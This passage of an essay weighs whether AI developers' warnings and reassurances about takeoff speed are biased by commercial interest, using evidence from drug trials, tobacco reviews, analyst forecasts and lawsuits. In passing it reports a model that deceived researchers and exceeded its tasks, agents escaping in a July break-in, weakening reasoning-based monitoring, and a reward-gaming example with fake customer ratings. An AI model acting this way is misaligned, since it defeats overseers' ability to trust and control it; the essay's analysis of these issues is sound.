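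These five warnings are connected, so counting them as independent would overestimate the evidence. Pachocki and Amodei both signed the letter, Anthropic endorsed it by pointing to its own June article, and Amodei then cited Pachocki. The public evidence behind the warnings comes from two companies' measurements of their own work. Both sets of measurements show AI doing more of the research, but they don't directly show how much faster the models improve as a result.

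### Whether the warnings were statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that would hurt whoever makes it if people believed it. Such statements deserve extra weight because people seldom invent things that will hurt them. If the 2026 warnings are statements of this kind, a listener should trust them more than OpenAI's reassuring statements of 2025.

There is a reasonable case that these warnings run against the developers' commercial interests. A company that tells a government its models may soon escape control is inviting restrictions, and the suspensions earlier in the year had made these a real prospect. Amodei later asked for restrictions explicitly. His November plan would let the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Pachocki's essay also says that OpenAI's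 ability to rely on its main method for monitoring its models, which is to read the reasoning they write down, was "progressively diminishing". That admission is unlikely to reassure customers or regulators.

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Anthropic was winning the race and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. The offering shows that his worry had not overridden the business plan. It is weaker evidence that he exaggerated the speed of progress, since a chief executive who expected rapid progress would also want to raise money quickly.

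Karpf's objection to the proposals themselves is more convincing. He notes that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Rivals would have to pay for new procedures, while Anthropic would mostly carry on as before.

Richard Socher, who runs a competing startup, adds that slowing everyone equally keeps the leader in front. If the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and everyone agrees to halve the speed of progress, the rival needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can sell the best product for longer. The leader gives up what it would have earned from better models in the meantime, but much less than it would lose by slowing down alone. Amodei made a similar point in favour of his plan, writing that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In its June article,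 Anthropic likewise said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which means it need not give anything up until the others agree.

A joint slowdown is worse for a company that is behind than for one that is ahead, so a wish to preserve a lead is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's support than for Anthropic's. But OpenAI had another possible motive. Its models had just caused the summer's most embarrassing incident, and an industry-wide slowdown would make its competitors share the consequences.

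David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry takes control of the rules meant to restrain it. He had made a related argument in September, when he told the companies to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wanted AI to be kept in check by product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than by a system of government approvals. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him saying that the fears were "becoming a panic".

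The proposals partly support the charge of capture. A company seeking capture would likely ask for audits and assessments that small rivals can barely afford, and Amodei did ask for audits and assessments. Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's, though Willison (2026) notes that the company denies ever having sought a ban on models that anyone can download. But a company seeking capture would also want protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws, and Amodei asked for neither. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that federal law should be mostly a floor that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability.

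Proof of regulatory capture would not settle how fast AI will progress. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that AI needs regulation, but that its design should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. A person can reject a company's draft law and still accept the company's evidence that AI research is speeding up.

The charge of hype is more relevant to speed, because exaggerating what AI can do also advertises it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June article. Anthropic's caveats about its own figures are some evidence that the article isn't pure marketing, although admitting small weaknesses also makes the rest more persuasive. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July letter, rejected both the hype and the capture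 charges and vouched for the sincerity of the signers he knows. His testimony is evidence against the claim that they are lying, but sincere people's interests can still affect their judgment.

Some parts of the 2026 warnings were statements against interest, such as Pachocki's admission about monitoring and Amodei's defence of liability. But the warnings as a whole were not, because their claim that AI was advancing quickly probably helped both companies with investors.

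### Words and costly acts

Companies lose little by issuing warnings, so it helps to look at what they have given up. An act is good evidence of a belief if the company chose it freely, lost something its rivals kept, and had no ordinary business reason for it. Few of the companies' acts in 2026 meet all three conditions.

The best known example is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and had expected it to be a major improvement, especially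 at working without human help.

OpenAI held the model back voluntarily, at a real cost. But a model that ignores instructions is a bad product, and OpenAI could wait because it had launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that same month. The decision is decent evidence that OpenAI takes misbehaviour seriously. It is little evidence of how fast the company thinks AI is improving, since a developer that expected slow progress would have had the same reasons to hold the model back.

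Altman has also said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training. Pausing is closer to a sacrifice, because a company that stops training while its rivals continue will fall behind. In the remarks Axios reported, he did not say how long the pause lasted or how much training it covered. OpenAI also had to find out how its agents had escaped, which would be a good reason to pause whether progress is gradual or fast.

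Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April because of the danger to computer security, but by June it had made an equally powerful model available to some customers. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company's decisions closely, thinks that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure.

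The government imposed the suspension of Fable 5 and the delay to GPT-5.6, so neither should count as restraint by the companies. This is easy to overlook when the whole industry seems to slow down. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote on 19 August that the leading developers seemed to be "sort of paused", though they had no formal agreement. He said one thing that could slow them in practice was a White House plan to vet the most capable models before wide release. OpenAI's three launches followed in September.

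In the LessWrong post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) argues that this record refutes the warnings. The writer recalls that the heads of the same companies signed a statement about the risks of AI in 2023 and then "stepped on the gas". After the calls for pacing in 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The writer concludes that people should ignore anything the companies say about the risks.

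That conclusion is too strong, because a company that sincerely feared rapid progress might behave much the same way. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer to stop together. A listener should therefore expect continued releases from sincere and insincere companies alike. The record is still some evidence, because a company that was worried enough would accept some loss even without an agreement, and each year it accepts none makes its worry less credible.

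The argument on LessWrong also combines the companies' claims about speed and danger into one, although their conduct supports the first and counts against the second. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that the company could make its models better at mathematics research with more effort, but gives this lower priority because self-improvement and automated safety research are more urgent. A company that thought self-improvement was decades away would be unlikely to make that choice. OpenAI's research priorities therefore suggest that it believes its forecast of speed, but they also make its call for "extreme caution" less credible.

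Outsiders would learn more if they could see how companies divide their computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly disclose this and that an independent auditor verify it. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on research into making AI more capable and 4 percent on other research, which includes safety. If the company moved much of that 64 percent to safety work or to serving customers, it would slow its own progress, and others could check that it had done so. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power across companies from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

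### A developer who still expects manageable progress

Not every developer was alarmed. Socher is the chief executive of Recursive, a startup that is trying to build AI that improves itself and has raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a talk on 7 December in which he argued that the process will remain under control. He said that self-improvement lies "on a spectrum" and is not a switch that suddenly sends everything out of control. He was claiming that progress will come without sudden jumps and can be corrected, but he did not claim that it would be slow.

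He first argued that physical limits remain, because robots that build robots would still need supplies and AI that improves itself would still need computing power. This is a fair reply to stories about factories that multiply overnight, but it applies much less to software that improves on chips a company already owns. He also said that people stay in charge because they define the rewards that the AI learns from. His own example suggests how hard it is to define them well. An AI told to raise a company's customer satisfaction score might create a million bots to call the service line and give top ratings. If the company insists on real customers, the AI might give each caller a $1,000 gift certificate.

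Socher's second main argument was that the profit motive will keep AI in check, because a company that has spent billions on a badly misaligned system will turn it off. That works if the company notices the fault in time, can still turn the system off, and bears most of the damage itself. The protection is much weaker when others bear the damage. As further reassurance, Recursive released a 40-billion-parameter coding model that people can run on their own laptops. Outsiders can learn something from examining it, but a model of that size can't show how a far more capable self-improving system would behave. Socher conceded that AI trained to hack will keep getting better at it, and called this "a major issue".

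These claims fit his company's interests closely. Recursive needs investors to believe that self-improvement will work, and it needs regulators and the public to believe that it will stay under control. Socher would also lose from a general slowdown, since his company has no lead to protect. His point that equal slowing favours the leader is as self-interested as the proposals he was criticising, but the arithmetic behind it is correct.

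### Assigning a direction

A listener who wants to decide which way a developer's interests push can use the following rule:

1. Write down the exact claim, and separate its parts. Speed, danger, the developer's ability to keep control, and any request for new rules each get their own entry.
2. For each part, go through the five audiences and mark whether belief would help or hurt the company. Use evidence from that company at that date, such as a planned share sale, a bill before the legislature or a lead over rivals.
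3. Assign a direction if all the important effects agree, or if evidence shows that one of them clearly outweighs the rest. Otherwise leave the direction undetermined.
4. Imagine that the company had said the opposite. If an equally good motive comes to mind for that statement too, the motive should not decide the matter.

OpenAI's interests clearly favored its 2025 claim that releasing products helps safety. If believed, the claim would have reassured customers and staff and weakened the case for binding rules, and no audience would have punished the company for it. Socher's claim that self-improving AI will stay manageable is similar. Anthropic's interests also favored its September 2026 claim that AI was advancing much faster, though less clearly. With a share sale approaching, the gain from investors probably outweighed the effects on other audiences, so a listener should suspect some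 exaggeration of speed. Pachocki's admission about monitoring goes against OpenAI's interests with almost every audience.

It is harder to tell which way Anthropic's interests push Amodei's claim that this progress could outrun human control. The claim could win Anthropic recruits and influence over legislation, but it could also frighten customers or bring another suspension, and nobody outside the company can say with much confidence which effect is larger. Critics could also have found a motive if he had said that Anthropic had everything under control. The claim may still be badly biased, but a listener who doesn't know in which direction has no grounds for correcting it towards either alarm or calm.

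## How interests distort forecasts, and by how much

OpenAI gains if people believe that releasing products makes AI safer, but that alone doesn't show that the gain affected what its leaders think or say. An interest can distort a forecast in four ways. Leaders may state something they don't believe. They may sincerely reason their way to the convenient answer, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. People who would have given a different answer may never have founded or joined the company, or may have left it, so the group leans one way even though none of its members has changed their mind. This is called a selection effect. Finally, a company with mixed findings may publish only the ones that suit it.

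### Telling the four routes apart

All four can produce the same sentence in a press release, so a listener needs other evidence to tell them apart.

| Route | What happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misstatement | The speaker privately expects something else | Internal messages or plans that contradict the public forecast |
| Motivated reasoning | The speaker believes the forecast but weighed the evidence unevenly | The same people's forecasts move when their stake changes and the evidence doesn't |
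| Selection | People with other views are missing from the company | Staff held their views before they joined, and people who declined or left hold different ones |
| Selective publication | Staff have a range of findings, and outsiders see some of them | A complete register of findings looks different from the published ones |

The way interests distort a forecast also affects which remedy could work. Penalties for false statements may deter executives from lying, but they won't correct bias in executives who believe what they say. Those executives may benefit from examining their own reasoning, but that won't add the views of people who never applied for a job at an AI developer.

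*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares AI developers with tobacco companies, whose representatives told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". To say that companies knew better is to accuse them of lying, which requires proof of what they knew. For tobacco, that proof came largely from internal documents that lawsuits forced the companies to release.

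AI developers have released a little evidence of their private reasoning. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI launched with a promise of openness, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed colleagues in response to a concern about a rapid takeoff. He wrote that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the best strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, during its dispute with Elon Musk. The email shows that a leader's private reasons can differ from the public ones, but it doesn't show that OpenAI disbelieved what it wrote about gradual progress in 2025.

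Selective publication is easiest to prove where a full list of studies exists. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration, which judges the results itself. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 registered trials with what medical journals had published. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 were published with their unfavourable results. A doctor who read every published trial would have found 94 percent of them favourable, but the agency had judged only 51 percent of the registered trials positive. In a 2022 update, Turner and colleagues found that companies had openly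 reported about half of the unfavourable trials of newer antidepressants, a large improvement.

Nobody keeps such a list for AI developers. A company may poll its researchers on how much AI speeds them up, or have several teams forecast the next model's abilities, but outsiders learn only of the polls and forecasts it decides to release. Pressure can also come from colleagues. Yampolskiy recalls that some senior researchers worried about how a paper on deliberately harmful AI would affect research funding, and contacted the people who had written it.

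### Taking sides in a lawsuit

Motivated reasoning is hard to show in real companies, because executives choose their employers and have reasons to bluff. An experiment can remove both problems. The best-known one, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), paired students as opposing sides in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had the same pages.

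Each student then guessed how much a judge who had read those pages had awarded the motorcyclist. The judge had awarded $30,560. A guess within $5,000 of that earned a small bonus, and the experimenters did not show the guesses to the other side, so nobody gained by exaggerating. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without agreement cost each of them $5,000 of the experiment's currency in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied.

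When students learned their side before reading the testimony, the motorcyclist's guess averaged about $18,500 higher than the driver's, a gap equal to three fifths of the actual award. When they learned it only after reading the testimony and guessing, the gap was about $7,000. These students had no side when they guessed, so their gap can only be chance, and it shows how much chance can move an average in an experiment of this size. The bias also made settlement less likely, with 28 percent of pairs failing to settle when they knew their sides from the start, compared with 6 percent when they learned them late.

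Three of the four routes can't explain this result, because the students had no reason to lie, the experimenters assigned their sides at random, and every guess went into the data. The remaining route is that people read testimony differently once they have a side. Lecture slides by the economist Autor (2006), *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, give the reason for the design, which is that people find it easier to interpret information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

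Later work supports the direction of the effect better than its size. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their side early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data put most of the weight on no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful, partly because the students who failed to settle had weighed the legal arguments in their own favour, as the original explanation predicts.

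Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a large effect in a different setting. Over six semesters, 391 law students were randomly assigned to argue for the petitioner, argue for the respondent or act as judges in a mock Supreme Court argument. In an anonymous survey straight afterwards, more than half of those who argued for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who argued for the respondent. The students who played judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less, and they were no less biased than a class that had known for five days.

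These students had no money at stake, and by the time they answered they no longer had a client. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because people keep favouring their side after they no longer have a reason to. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer could come to favour the company's view simply by working on its products, and selling the engineer's shares would not necessarily remove that bias.

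Most simple remedies for this bias have failed. Spamann reminded half of the students in two semesters that they were now answering as neutral observers, but their predictions were just as biased as the other students'. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes a similar experiment in which people investigated a cheating case for a university or for the accused student. They favoured their side despite instructions to be fair and objective. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that offering students 100 euros for an accurate prediction didn't help either. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes earlier work in which students who were told about the bias expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune.

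The researchers in that last paper did find one way to reduce the bias. They asked half of their business students to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 among these students and $21,783 among the rest, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. The exercise may not work as well on people with more to lose. Stark and Milyavsky report that another team tried it with practising lawyers on their real cases and could not reproduce the benefit. In their own study of 468 law students, it reduced bias in predictions of the court's decision but not in opinions about a fair settlement.

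A developer's assurance that it is aware of its own bias should therefore count for little. A detailed written case against its own forecast should count for more, though the lawyers' result is a reason not to expect too much from it. By this standard, Google DeepMind did better than OpenAI in 2025, because its researchers listed specific ways their assumption of continuity could fail, while OpenAI mainly said it was open to being wrong.

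Practising lawyers also make large errors in real cases. Kiser, Asher and McShane, in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, compared the last offers in 2,054 lawsuits with what the parties later got at trial or arbitration. Stark and Milyavsky report that 61 percent of plaintiffs had turned down an offer better than their eventual result, at an average cost of $43,100. Only 24 percent of defendants made the equivalent mistake, but it cost them $1.14 million on average. These figures overstate how wrong lawyers usually are, because cases tend to settle when both sides judge them realistically, which leaves too many misjudged cases in the sample.

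As in the lawsuit, the evidence about takeoff is ambiguous and the forecaster has a side. The stakes are far larger and the role lasts for years, so the bias could well be stronger. The students could also win a bonus for guessing what a judge had already decided, while an executive who forecasts a gradual takeoff won't find out whether the forecast was right until it is too late for the answer to be useful.

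### How selection works without dishonesty

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, a chapter in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that people who understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies", and that those who did start them had convinced themselves that things would be fine. The first claim is about selection and the second is about motivated reasoning. The evidence for the first is mixed. The same chapter quotes Altman, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. It also quotes Musk as having decided that AI was coming whether he took part or not, and as saying he would "rather be a participant". Founders like these saw the danger, so if selection operated on them, it favoured people who thought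 they could manage the danger or could do nothing to prevent it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how such a group can form even if everybody is honest and competent. The curse arises when any one of several parties can alone take a step that affects everyone. Each party estimates, with some error, whether the step would be good. The step happens if even one party's estimate is too favourable, so it happens more often than it should, and increasingly so as the number of parties grows.

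Suppose ten teams are deciding whether to found an AI company, and a takeoff would actually last four years. Each team makes an honest estimate of its length, and the estimates scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. A team goes ahead only if it expects the takeoff to last more than six years, because it thinks it needs that long to find and repair faults.

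- Any one team has a 16 percent chance of going ahead.
- The chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82 percent.
- The teams that go ahead expect a takeoff of about seven years on average.

A journalist who interviewed the founders would hear "seven years", when the true figure is four. None of the founders distorted their estimates, and before the decision they were no more likely to be wrong than the teams that stayed out. Interviewing more founders wouldn't help, because they were all selected in the same way.

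The example's result depends on the filter. If people found companies because they expect rapid progress and want responsible people in charge of it, the same arithmetic implies that founders as a group will overestimate the speed of takeoff. The example also requires the teams' errors to be independent, and teams that have all read the same papers have fewer than ten independent opinions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg add that the curse can also prevent useful actions, because the most worried party decides when any one party can block a step.

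"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that a party about to act alone should consider what the others' inaction implies. A founder who knows that nine capable teams looked at the same prospect and declined should lower their own estimate of its value. In practice, founders rarely know who declined or why.

Selection continues after a company is founded, because staff who disagree may leave. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and a year later he was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a rapid takeoff. One departure can't establish a pattern, but a company could test for one by asking recruits for a dated forecast on their first day and later comparing the forecasts of those who stayed with those of people who left.

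Money can produce a similar filter across a whole field of research. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, built a mathematical model of scientists testing whether a new drug is better than the old treatment. The scientists are honest but use different methods, some of which tend to make the new drug look good regardless of its true value. In each round they run experiments, share the results and update their opinions. The manufacturer funds scientists whose methods favour its drug, which lets them run more experiments and contribute a larger share of the results everyone reads. Newcomers then copy the methods of the most productive laboratories. Scientists in the field can end up confident in the wrong conclusion, even though the manufacturer never asked anyone to change a method or a result.

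Their main example is a class of heart drugs. Some researchers tested whether these drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, while others thought the test should be whether patients lived longer. The drugs did well on the heartbeat test, and industry funded the researchers who used it. When a large trial counted deaths, it had to stop early, in 1989, because more patients were dying on two of the drugs than on placebo.

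The same thing could happen in AI research. Scores averaged over many tasks tend to rise smoothly, while single-task scores and real-world failures change more abruptly. If developers give computing power and access mostly to people who study averages, the published record will make progress look smoother than it is, even if each paper is sound. Nobody has measured whether this happens. One way to find out would be to check which methods researchers used before they received a company's support, since Holman and Bruner's model predicts that the support would not change their methods.

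### Bias sizes from other fields

In medicine, tobacco research, finance and construction, researchers have compared interested parties' claims with those of other people or with later outcomes.

Drug research has the most data. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If half of the other studies reach a favourable conclusion, about two thirds of sponsored ones do. The usual checks of study quality didn't account for the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better on keeping doctors and patients unaware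 of who was getting which treatment. The review added 27 papers to the 48 in an earlier version, and the results hardly changed.

Companies may also sponsor studies of better drugs, which would explain some of the difference without bias. Oostrom (2024) ruled this out in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials in which different sponsors tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other. The same drug appeared about 36 percent more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. She attributes much of this gap to selective publication.

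A developer's technical paper on AI progress is a little like a sponsored drug trial, because the company chooses what to test and what to publish. Sponsored trials are still biased despite having fixed protocols, control groups and a regulator that sees the unpublished results, and forecasts of takeoff have none of these safeguards.

Reviews of research on passive smoking show what can happen with fewer safeguards. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 such reviews. Passive smoking was judged not harmful in 29 of the 31 reviews whose writers had links to the tobacco industry (94 percent), compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent). After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, date and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that industry links multiplied the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion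 by 88, although with so few articles the plausible range ran from 16 to 477.

The writers collected no new data. They read much the same research and had to judge what it showed overall. People who forecast takeoff from benchmark trends, economic models and the history of other technologies have to do the same, so this is the closest of the four fields to takeoff forecasting. It is also an extreme case, because the industry was looking for people who would defend it, and we can't tell from the figures whether it persuaded these writers or picked ones who already agreed with it.

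Reviews of research on sugary drinks have since shown a similar pattern. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013) examined 18 conclusions from systematic reviews about whether the drinks cause weight gain. Reviewers with no conflict of interest found a link in ten of their 12 conclusions, while reviewers with ties to the food industry called the evidence insufficient in five of their six. The sample is small, but the gap is again far wider than in drug trials.

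Financial analysts make real forecasts that can be checked within about a year. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. An underwriter is the bank that manages such a sale, and it wants the shares to do well. Just after a sale, analysts at the underwriter issued about 50 percent more "buy" recommendations for the company than analysts elsewhere. Over the following year, the shares they recommended did about 18 percentage points worse than those that outside analysts recommended. The underwriters' analysts usually had closer contact with the company, but their better access to information didn't make up for the conflict of interest.

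Selection may explain this optimism too. A company going public may choose the bank whose analyst already admires it most, in which case the analyst's enthusiasm would be sincere and would predate the fee. Still, regulation seems to have helped. After American regulators separated analysts from investment banking in the early 2000s, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that analysts at affiliated banks were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, though they remained reluctant to issue pessimistic ones.

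Like the analyst, an AI executive has inside knowledge and an employer that profits from optimism. But investors can check how an analyst's past recommendations turned out. Takeoff will happen at most once, so nobody can build a record of forecasting it or get better at it through practice or the embarrassment of being wrong.

When the promoters of large construction projects forecast the cost, the forecast is usually too low. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and final costs of 258 railways, bridges, tunnels and roads. Almost nine in ten cost more than the estimate, and the average overrun was 28 percent (45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads). Estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that promoters were lying, because honest mistakes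 would be too high about as often as too low and would become smaller with experience.

That inference is too quick, because selection can produce the same pattern, as Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls*. If honest planners propose many projects and a government builds those that look cheapest for what they offer, it will mostly pick projects whose planners happened to guess too low. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse, and experience doesn't remove it. The 28 percent figure also has no comparison group, so it doesn't separate bias from the ordinary causes of overruns, such as bad ground and changes of plan. Critics of Flyvbjerg's work argue that he measured from estimates made too early. A later study of Dutch projects, in which Flyvbjerg took part, found an average overrun of less than 20 percent.

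An AI developer is also promoting a project whose failure would mostly harm others. Construction data therefore suggest the likely direction of errors in its forecasts, but not their size, because a percentage of a budget can't be converted into years of takeoff.

Bias was modest in the drug trials, where a protocol and a regulator limited the researchers' choices, and enormous in the tobacco reviews, where writers only had to interpret a disputed literature. A developer's claim that its benchmark scores have risen smoothly is closer to the drug trials, because others can rerun the benchmark, and may deserve only a small discount. The same developer's claim that its staff will find and repair dangerous faults in time is closer to the tobacco reviews and may deserve a large one.

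### What company staff expect

In the available comparisons, people at AI companies expect faster progress than outsiders do. If commercial interest made them expect gradual progress, they should expect slower progress than outsiders.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Some worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others at universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Most of the 25 expected AI to move gradually from assisting researchers to working as an autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would follow. Seventeen expected companies or governments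 to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public view. The sample is small and not random, but this is the most useful of the comparisons because the researchers were asked about takeoff itself.

*The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports a larger gap. In polls taken that August, 91 percent of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the 52-point gap comes mostly from different expectations about the next few years rather than from ignorance of current products.

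Outside specialists sometimes expect even slower progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with strong records in forecasting contests when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the forecasters, assuming AI reaches that point this century. These dates aren't directly comparable with the Anthropic figures, because doing every such job is much harder than making one great discovery.

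Both surveys asked when AI will reach some level, but a person can expect that early and still expect a gradual takeoff. Neither survey asked whether people will be able to correct AI's faults. Insiders seem more confident than the public on the related question of whether AI will turn out well. In an interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a "night and day" difference between AI experts' optimism and the public's fear that AI may be impossible to control. However, Pew's experts were not specifically company staff.

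On this evidence, staff lean towards expecting rapid progress, and any bias they have towards reassurance is more likely to affect their views on control than on speed. This is consistent with the companies' statements in 2025, in which they promised that the transition would be manageable but hardly ever that it would be slow.

The surveys don't show why staff expect faster progress. Staff may know more because they have used models that outsiders haven't seen, they may have joined because they already expected rapid progress, or their shares and daily work may have persuaded them. A company could test the first explanation by comparing researchers who use its unreleased models with staff who don't, such as those in its legal or finance departments. If knowledge is the cause, the second group should answer more like the public. Surveying the same recruits repeatedly would help to distinguish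 between the other two explanations. Anthropic's published figures don't include either comparison.

Spamann observes of his law students that when random groups give systematically different predictions about the same event, at least one group must be biased, but the difference alone doesn't show which. Staff and the public are not random groups, so their disagreement shows even less about who is biased.

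### Motives on both sides

A defender of the companies may object, correctly, that a motive doesn't refute a belief. The passive-smoking reviews are an example. Medical researchers know that the industry's writers were wrong because of studies of people who lived with smokers. Barnes and Bero's figures explain the error, but researchers would know about it even if nobody had asked who paid the writers.

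Yampolskiy is suspicious of the industry, but he also answers the gradual view with an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's financial interests. His survey lists "soft takeoff", meaning a gradual one, among the common arguments for not worrying about AI. He replies that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst case.

Deliberate misstatement is a partial exception. If a company's internal papers showed that its best-informed staff expected a rapid takeoff while its press office promised a gradual one, a listener should consider a rapid takeoff more likely. The staff's private forecast matters because they have good evidence, and the company's motive for hiding it adds no further evidence.

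The companies can also point out that their critics have motives. MIRI depends on donors who fear advanced AI, and its leaders have spent much of their careers arguing that the danger is extreme. Academics may gain standing by doubting the companies, and rivals may gain time to catch up. Critics are also self-selected, since few people who think AI is safe apply to work at an organisation that wants to stop it. Yampolskiy describes people who doubt the danger as rejecting the "scientific consensus" of the AI safety community. But people mostly join that community because they are already worried, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

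Critics have far less money at stake, but they could still be biased, since Spamann's students became biased in 40 minutes without any money. A more important difference is that developers control most of the unpublished evidence. Both sides can exaggerate public findings, but selective publication is mainly a problem on the companies' side.

Averaging a developer's and a critic's forecasts works only if the truth lies between them. Suppose a plaintiff expects an award of $60,000, a defendant expects $40,000, and the judge awards $30,000. Each has leaned towards their own side, as we would expect from the experiments, but both also began too high, perhaps because the testimony was vivid. Their average, $50,000, is further from the actual award than the defendant's guess. A developer and a critic who have both read the same few papers on AI progress can share an error in the same way.

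## Working out the discount

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is better than averaging for working out how much a developer's forecast should change a listener's view. Nobody has measured the inputs it needs for AI developers, so the probabilities and forecasts in the calculations below are only illustrative. The calculations still show which inputs matter most and reveal some common mistakes.

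### Statements that takeoff will be gradual

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A listener who gives gradual takeoff a 60 percent chance has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. When a developer says that takeoff will be gradual, the rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

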